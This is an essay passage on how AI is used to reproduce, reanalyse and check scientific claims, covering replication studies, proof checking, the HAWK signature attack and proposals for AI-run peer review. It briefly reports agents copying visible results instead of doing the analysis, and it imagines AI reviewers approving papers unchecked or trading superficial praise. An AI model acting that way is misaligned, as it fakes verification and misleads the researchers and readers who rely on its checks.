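AI has probably made the most progress in reproduction. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, drew a sample of 384 quantitative studies from three leading political science journals, published between 2010 and 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, managed the work:

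1. It found and downloaded each study's data and code.
2. It fixed problems such as broken file paths, and the authors' own programs then did the calculations.
3. The system compared the results with every coefficient in the paper's main regression tables, to the same number of decimal places.
4. If the numbers didn't match, it could try up to three rounds of repairs.

Where the materials were accessible, all the coefficients matched in 237 of 251 papers, or 94.4%. The other 133 papers in the sample lacked usable materials, so AI could not reproduce them. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of papers that reproduce fully rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted new data-sharing rules to 79.8% afterwards. The increase came especially from journals that checked the code themselves or paid someone else to.

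A rerun shows that the published numbers came from the stated data and code. It can't catch bad luck in the original sample or a mistake in the code, because the same data and code will give the same numbers again. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, rerunning the analyses would reproduce all 125 positive results, including the 45 false ones. Rerunning the health database analysis would also reproduce its 50 chance findings.

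### Writing the analysis again

An AI agent that writes its own code from a paper's description of its methods might catch some of the mistakes that rerunning the original code would repeat. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tried this with 48 social science papers. The agents received the data, a description of the methods, and tables with the numbers removed. They could not see the paper, its results or its code. This precaution mattered because agents in early versions could see the results and often copied them.

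The three best agents matched the direction of the original coefficients more than 85% of the time, and their estimates fell within the original margin of error more than 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, though its results depended heavily on the software around it. Most of the discrepancies arose because the papers had not described their methods fully, which would have caused human readers the same trouble.

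People had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, so the test measures how often agents can recover reproducible results, but not how often they would notice a result that wasn't reproducible.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, June 2026) included less certain claims. For each of 180 studies, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 one claim, the paper and a dataset. The model chose its own analysis and ran it five times. For 11 studies it never produced a usable estimate. For the rest, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24% of cases. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, came that close in 34% and 31% of cases.

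People had reanalysed 82 of these studies as well.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

This does not show that the AI did better than the human analysts, because a program that endorsed every published claim would score 100% in the top row and catch no errors. The human analysts could choose any defensible method, while the model had instructions to test the published claim using the paper. Its estimates correlated moderately with the original ones (0.46) but barely with the human analysts' (0.11).

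Some evidence suggests that Claude wasn't just following the paper. Its estimates were about as close to the originals when it saw only the abstract, and asking it to be sceptical instead of supportive changed the rate of close matches by only four percentage points. But to test whether it can catch false claims, researchers would need to include many that they knew the data did not support.

### Finding the mistakes

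In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people find real errors. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. Members of "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

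| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People with ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Major errors were those that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. People working with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many of these as people working alone, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. They may have looked less carefully because they had help, or spent their time dealing with ChatGPT's suggestions. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

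The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, but the events took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Xu and Yang's system reached 94.4% less than two years later. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that system used purpose-built software, while the AI-led teams had to relay messages to a chatbot by hand.

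The result for major errors may hold for longer, because it depends partly on how people behave when they have an AI assistant, but it needs to be retested with current models. For now, a journal that replaced careful human checks with AI-assisted ones could reproduce just as many papers but miss more major errors.

Cost is the best reason to use AI anyway. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one economics paper, and most journals don't pay for this. Even a checker that succeeded 37% of the time could be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise examine, if people looked into its failures before blaming the authors.

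### When nobody can check the audit

An AI check can itself need checking. An anonymous AI audit of research by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman led to a dispute in October 2026. According to Kelkar, the person who had AI agents carry out the audit shared neither data nor code.

When a reanalysis by AI agents disagrees with a published result, the original authors or the agents may have made an error, or the paper may have left out a step, as many papers in Kohler and colleagues' test did. Kohler and colleagues had both the original code and the agents' code, so they could trace each discrepancy to its source. Readers of the anonymous audit had no such way to tell which explanation was right.

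The audit's author had another AI agent check the results, but this helps less than it seems to. If all the agents misread a variable in the same way, they will agree and still be wrong. An audit should meet at least the standard it applies to its target, which means publishing the code, the full record of what the agents did and, where legal, the data. Those files would also have let the economists' defenders and critics argue about particular lines of code, and they could have settled those arguments in days.

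### Collecting new data

Replication can catch chance results that reproduction would repeat, but AI speeds up replication much less. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 19 claims from the SCORE programme that human teams had already tried to replicate. Fourteen of the human replications had met their criteria for success. The agents had to understand each claim, find suitable new data on the web, plan and run the analysis, and interpret the result. They designed and ran the analyses well but struggled to find the data.

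These cases were easier than most because Nguyen and colleagues chose only observational studies for which people had already found new data online or in archives. An agent that got better at searching could probably learn to find such data, but it couldn't find data that nobody has collected. A psychologist who wants to retest ego depletion needs about 2,000 people to do a task, and a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment prevents deaths over five years has to wait five years.

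AI could still shorten a replication by writing the plan, preparing the materials and analysing the results. Suppose a replication takes two months of preparation, six months of data collection and two months of analysis. If AI cut the preparation and analysis to a day each, the project would take about six months instead of ten. But if AI also doubled the number of new claims and nobody collected data any faster, the share of claims that anyone could test would fall.

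### Checking claims against the literature

A quicker option is to ask an AI system whether the existing literature supports a claim. In October 2026, Ai, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* They used 718 claims, such as whether one protein activates another, from databases that experts maintain. The agent programs Claude Code and Codex searched for papers and judged each claim. Their verdicts matched the experts' on 74% to 86% of claims in molecular biology, 55% and 57% of claims about planets around other stars, and only about a fifth of claims in nuclear physics.

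The nuclear physics score was low mostly because both programs answered "uncertain" to more than half of the claims. Answering "uncertain" is better than guessing, but the experts accepted 77 of the 85 claims, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored 91%.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a simpler method, reading only five abstracts per claim, it agreed with the experts on about 52% of 406 biology claims. It made a more worrying mistake, calling too many claims refuted because it had found no clear support for them. Treating missing evidence this way can lead to rejecting true claims that don't yet have clear support, as a scientist in 1890 would have rejected Mendel's laws.

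Even a perfect score would show only that an AI system can work out what experts currently accept. In 1955 such a system could have scored well by denying that bacteria cause ulcers. An AI system like this would be useful for catching new papers that accidentally contradict established facts. But if editors used it to screen submissions, it could strengthen human referees' existing preference for familiar claims.

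### Mathematics

Mathematicians can check some AI results far more quickly because they don't need new data. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn each point into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture said that whenever a map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo it.

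A single map can refute the Jacobian conjecture if it has a constant determinant and sends two different points to the same place, since no map could send that place back to both. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and try the two points. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

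The invariant subspace problem needed a more elaborate check. A spinning globe moves every point except those on its axis, so the axis is a smaller space that the rotation maps to itself. A separable complex Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, and a bounded linear operator is a well-behaved kind of transformation of it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator must also map some smaller closed space to itself, other than the single point at zero. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such space to itself.

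The website Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. The author's fame and how surprising the result is do not affect the outcome.

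People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original question, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. This check is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof, and several people can do it independently on the same day.

In the earlier arithmetic, a claim that started with odds of one in 10,000 needed to pass five ordinary tests before a field could be 99% sure of it. A proof checker almost never passes a false proof, so one run can be enough, and waiting another ten years for the textbooks would add little.

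The mathematical results were very hard to find but are quick to check, so mathematicians could deal with a flood of false proofs with little effort if authors had to submit them in a form that a computer could verify. In much of the rest of science, nearly the opposite is true. An AI agent can write a paper linking a habit to a disease in half an hour, but testing the link properly may take thousands of volunteers and several years.

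## What would filter theories if they changed in months

A field can accept false claims faster without holding more of them at once if researchers also refute them faster. Suppose 100 false claims enter a field each year, and each year researchers refute 20% of those that remain. The total settles at 500, because 20% of 500 is 100. A false claim then survives for about five years on average.

If AI made both steps ten times faster, 100 false claims would enter about every five weeks, and researchers would refute 20% of the standing ones over that time. There would still be 500 standing false claims, but each would last only about six months. If AI sped up entry alone, the number would rise to 5,000.

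| | False claims entering each year | False claims standing in the long run | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 100 | 500 | 5 years |
| Entry and removal both ten times faster | 1,000 | 500 | 6 months |
| Entry ten times faster, researchers still refute 20% a year | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 years |
| Entry ten times faster, researchers still refute only 100 a year | 1,000 | Grows by 900 a year | Keeps rising |

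Even the figure of 5,000 assumes much more checking, since refuting 20% of them each year means refuting 1,000 instead of 100. If researchers can't check more than before, the number keeps growing.

Ten times as many errors need not make a field less reliable, though, because true claims arrive faster too. Suppose 100 true claims also enter a new field each year and stay. After 20 years at the old pace, about 500 of its 2,500 claims are false, or 20%. If claims enter ten times faster but only 20% of the false ones are still refuted each year, about 5,000 of 25,000 are false, which is the same share. If refutation also becomes ten times faster, only about 500 of 20,500 are false, or 2%. This is the best argument for acceleration, but it works only if checking speeds up too.

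Hu states the same condition, that science corrects itself only as long as it fixes errors as fast as it makes them. Hu added a second condition in reply to a reader, calling "self-correction that runs slower than the decisions it ought to inform" a poor safeguard. An error that lasts six months does little harm in a hospital that takes a year to change its treatments, but it can do a lot of harm in one that changes them within a week.

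### What limits each filter

The old filters were slow for different reasons, so AI will not speed them all up equally.

| What limits the speed | Examples | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Criticism, reanalysis, checking proofs | Most of the wait |
| Queues and permissions | Shared instruments, volunteers, ethics approvals | Some of it, with money and new rules |
| The calendar | Long trials, slow natural processes | Very little |
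| Human careers | Retirement, the training of scientists | Almost nothing |

AI already reruns many published analyses in hours, and it might also speed up the comparison of rival theories. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known experiments about equally well, but Einstein's proved far more fruitful over time. Physicists spent some of that time working out what each theory implied, and AI could do some of that work.

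Queues are harder to shorten. Blekhman mentions waiting lists for shared facilities, slow deliveries of specialised instruments, and failed experiments that need repeating. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review can't easily grow as fast as AI-generated ideas. That seems right, but part of this limit is money. A funder can halve a waiting list by buying a second microscope, without any AI.

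More money can also shorten some waits that seem fixed. Suppose a trial needs 200 deaths to compare two treatments, and 2% of the patients die each year. It would need 10,000 patient-years, which could mean 2,000 patients for five years or 10,000 for one. But if a drug starts to cause harm only in the fourth year of use, a one-year trial will miss the harm however many patients it enrolls. Astronomers had a similar problem when measuring parallax, because Earth takes six months to reach the far side of its orbit.

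A slow test can also produce results too late to be useful if its subject keeps changing. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes a randomised trial by the research group METR in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow some programmers down. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid doing their normal work without AI. By then, people had stopped using the tools from the first trial.

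Generational turnover would have almost no effect on which theories survive. If careers last 40 years, a field replaces about 1% of its members in six months, so a theory that gains and loses support in that time must do so by persuasion. The loss would be small, because there is little evidence that turnover favours true theories.

The slow training of scientists matters more. A doctoral student who takes five years would see ten theories replaced if each lasted six months. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, worry that a field could lose the ability to challenge the results it relies on. They want students to do the main steps of research without AI until they are competent, even if AI does those steps better. This would keep some people able to notice when AI is wrong, but it also means their number can't grow tenfold in a year.

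### A signature scheme withdrawn in a day

The recent case of HAWK shows how fast criticism can work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its sender. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which cryptographers try to break one another's candidates. After 18 months of evaluation, HAWK was one of nine schemes that advanced to the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

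On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that effectively halved the key strength of the cryptographic scheme HAWK, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

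The single day is slightly misleading, because Anthropic had told the designers privately in June. But even several weeks is much shorter than the years in which psychologists kept citing ego depletion favourably.

The experts had missed the flaw because they shared an assumption. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that HAWK came with a correct proof that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a certain mathematical puzzle. The attack solved the puzzle directly. The puzzle was easier than the designers had thought, and rechecking the proof would never have revealed that.

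The two years of review were still useful. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week, though finding an attack is easier once you know one exists. So AI apparently finished work that people had begun, and might have needed much longer without that work.

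HAWK also had two advantages that most theories lack. Nobody had deployed it, so withdrawing it embarrassed its designers a little but broke no one's software. A computer can also run the whole attack, so a sceptic can choose a secret key and see whether the attack recovers it.

Anthropic's second result, on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), was much harder to check. AES is a very widely used cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, which doesn't threaten the full cipher. The attack is still far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude found the method in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If Claude produced one such result every week, those two would fall about three results further behind each month.

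### When many checkers count as one

AI could do more of this checking, but the benefit depends on whether its tests are independent. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of fatal flaws. If ten such reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would all miss about one fatal flaw in ten million. If they were copies that failed on the same papers, they would all miss 20%. Similarly, in the earlier screening example, 97% of the claims that passed a second test were true when the tests were independent, but only 74% were true when the tests shared a flaw.

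AI systems learn from the published literature, so they can share its blind spots. When an Anthropic researcher first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, it judged the task impossible and wrote that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". It found the new attack only after the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something hard. If researchers asked such a system whether their field's consensus was sound, it might just repeat that consensus.

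Separate attempts can help even when the same model makes them. In the HAWK project, one AI agent rejected the idea crucial to the attack as infeasible, but a second agent found a way to use it. If the second agent had accepted the first one's verdict, the agents might have missed the attack.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a whole community taking advice from one AI system. The model places 100 scientists on an NK landscape, where the value of each choice depends on other choices. Each scientist's approach consists of 20 choices, and the AI can advise on ten of them. In each round, a scientist may copy a successful neighbour, try a change alone or ask the AI.

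The simplest AI advised everyone to make those ten choices the way the most successful scientist currently did. This reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% on average. The advice improved the final results only when scientists used it in moderation and the ten choices hardly depended on the other ten. Otherwise it helped the results little, and heavy use often made them worse.

The earlier example of a laboratory choosing a preparation, a dye and a microscope shows one reason. Suppose the best laboratory has new versions of all three, and the AI tells everyone to buy the new dye and microscope. If a laboratory with the old preparation did so, its score would fall from 0.60 to 0.43, so it would reject the advice and lose a turn it could have spent exploring. When the advice does work, everyone may adopt the same decent approach too early.

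Uniform advice did the most harm in the most capable communities. When scientists could explore 15 of the 20 choices on their own, the advice helped at first, but the early gains often turned into losses. When they could explore only five, they kept a small benefit.

The AI improved results under a much wider range of conditions when it gave each scientist personalised advice, recommending the single change that would help most given everything else that scientist was doing. With light use, this version also preserved diversity. Another version offered everyone a random choice from the top tenth of approaches, but this helped only when the problem split neatly into two parts.

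These results probably overstate the benefits of personalised advice, because the simulated adviser knew each scientist's exact situation and the true effect of every change. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried an adviser that sometimes erred, and the results were slightly worse but followed the same general pattern. All the simulated scientists could recognise bad advice at once, so the model shows how AI might cause premature convergence but is of little use for studying false acceptance.

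### Changing one's mind for the right reason

Theories can change in months only if somebody is willing to give them up. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis et al., 2026) compared 25 AI models with 73 researchers, 60 of them doctoral students. Each predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the likely gender of its authors, were associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and wrote a theory explaining why. They then saw the actual patterns and could revise their theories.

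The AI models changed their theories 42% more than people did, measured by how much the meaning of the text changed. But people made larger revisions when their predictions had been worse, while the size of the models' revisions was almost unrelated to how wrong their predictions had been.

Li and colleagues consider AI's readiness to drop a theory an advantage, and it could be. People had held these theories for only an hour or two, and a professor who had defended one for twenty years would presumably be more stubborn. But revision, like delay, corrects errors only if it is selective. A theorist who rewrites good and bad theories equally will lose some of the good ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have been writing a new answer to a longer prompt rather than updating a belief.

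People also gained more than AI models from pooling their predictions. On the main predictions about race, the average person and the average AI model were about equally accurate (0.411 and 0.416, where 1 is perfect). Pooling raised the human score to 0.584 but the AI score only to 0.475. The human theories varied more than twice as much in meaning, so their errors cancelled more often. AI did much better on one harder task, and this single study covered one social science topic, so it can't show that people are generally better at revising theories.

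Independent raters who didn't know the source of the theories preferred the AI ones, and they tended to rate longer, more elaborate theories higher. Yet elaborate theories did not predict the data any better. A referee who rewards elaboration would therefore be a poor filter, and AI can produce plenty of it.

AI agents that work together could also copy each other's bad habits. If one AI checker passed a paper without running the analysis and the others saw it get away with this, a hundred approvals might soon be weak evidence that a paper is sound. Like Zollman's doctors, the agents would have become less independent by communicating, though the doctors spread unlucky results rather than bad conduct.

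### Agreement that nobody has tested

This could lead to what Hu calls "synthetic consensus", in which people and machines reuse a claim without checking the evidence, the claim appears across papers, textbooks, databases and AI systems, and each reuse makes it look better supported. Hu distinguishes this from herd behaviour because the system can produce the appearance of agreement even if no individual is following the crowd.

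Much of this happened before AI. The 2003 paper on stress, genes and depression gathered thousands of citations while the evidence for it was weak. AI speeds up the process and adds a feedback loop, since models now learn from text that other models wrote. Hu cites work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that careless training on such text makes the rarer parts of the original material disappear. If minority theories are among those rarer parts, a future Mendel could become even harder to find.

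The idea of synthetic consensus is useful mainly for deciding what counts as evidence for a claim. A claim that has been repeated a thousand times but independently tested once has the support of one test. Hu applies the same standard to dissenters, who need independent evidence as much as the majority does.

In 2024, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett raised the related worry that AI could create "monocultures", in which scientists come to share the same methods or points of view. Researchers might then suffer from an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing that they have searched everywhere when they have only searched where their tools work well. Fazelpour and colleagues built their simulation to examine this worry. Their results support it for uniform advice, but personalised advice sometimes made the community slightly more varied than it would have been without AI.

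In July 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that AI might also prolong belief in wrong theories. Astronomers who put Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their orbits. AI could likewise make predictions so good, in any field, that nobody feels the need for a better theory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a model trained on ten million examples that could predict planetary orbits but had not learned the law of gravity.

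The danger is real, but the history is less one-sided than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They hold that accuracy could not decide between the Earth-centered and Sun-centered systems. That was roughly true of Copernicus's circles, but Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions much better, and this helped persuade astronomers that Earth moves. Better prediction can therefore expose a wrong theory as well as protect one. It probably protects more when a field rewards accuracy alone and nobody is working on an alternative. A reader also objected that the essay discusses the AI of 2025 rather than the very different systems that might follow. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect scientific norms to catch up in the long run.

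Planned Obsolescence is more hopeful about reaching consensus quickly. It argues that science's conservative rules of evidence are slow but valuable, because they let people with different prior opinions agree. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, perhaps eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. Planned Obsolescence suggests that consensus about the risks of AI could form much faster, "dragged along at the speed of AI", because AI keeps producing new evidence.

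That is plausible for questions where evidence arrives quickly. A computer could have shortened Arrhenius's calculations, but nobody in 1900 could have measured warming that had mostly not happened yet.

### Replacements for the wait

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes rules for a science in which AI agents do much of the research. Several of these rules would deliberately do what slow consensus did at best by accident.

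One proposal is to treat publication as provisional. The scientific record would list a paper's publication separately from the current standing of its claim, and would link each correction to the later work that depends on it. This matters more as science speeds up. If a field builds a new claim on the last one every two years and tests take ten years, five new claims may rest on an untested one. If it builds one every week and tests take six months, 26 new claims may rest on an untested one. If each new claim has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 77% with five claims and 26% with 26 claims.

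Heidari and Mohseni suggest labels that would help with this. They call a finding "verified" if someone has checked it by accepted methods, and "understood" only if people can also explain, defend and challenge it. Researchers would have to state in their papers when they rely on a finding that nobody understands, and they would first try to explain the findings whose failure would do the most harm. Doctors could still use drugs that work for unknown reasons, such as lithium.

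Hu wants corrections to spread through databases, textbooks and AI systems as effectively as the claims they correct. This could make researchers respond to a failed replication more as they do to a retraction, though it would not find new errors.

Another proposal, from Törnberg, would build the checking into publication. Authors would spend credits to submit a paper, and they or their AI agents could earn credits by reviewing other papers. If each paper needed three reviews, ten times as many papers would bring ten times as many reviews. Agents might trade superficial praise, so somebody would have to review the reviews. The credits would help with criticism and reanalysis, but a five-year trial would still take five years. Journals could mark claims that depend on such a trial as provisional until it ended.

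Törnberg also wants independent reviewers. They should come from different operators and, where possible, different families of AI models, and should record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. Li and colleagues suggest testing research teams of several people and one strong AI, and rewarding theorists for being both accurate and different from the rest. Research groups could also work separately until each had finished its first attempt, as the teams that made the black hole image did, rather than staying apart for years.

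There is less agreement about who should criticise published work. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI carry out replications but leave criticism after publication to humans, because people need a check that does not depend on the systems they are checking. That is a good reason to keep human critics, but only a weak reason to exclude AI. The attack on HAWK was criticism of a public design, and a rule against AI critics would have left the flaw in place for longer.

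Nobody knows yet which of these rules would work. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of AI agents the same tasks, including papers with known errors, under different rules and comparing how many errors each group corrects. Researchers could plant false findings in such experiments and count how many survive, which the experiments with human groups never did. They would have to use several different AI models, or the agents might all miss the same errors under every set of rules. Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that uses several of the rules, but reports no results from it.
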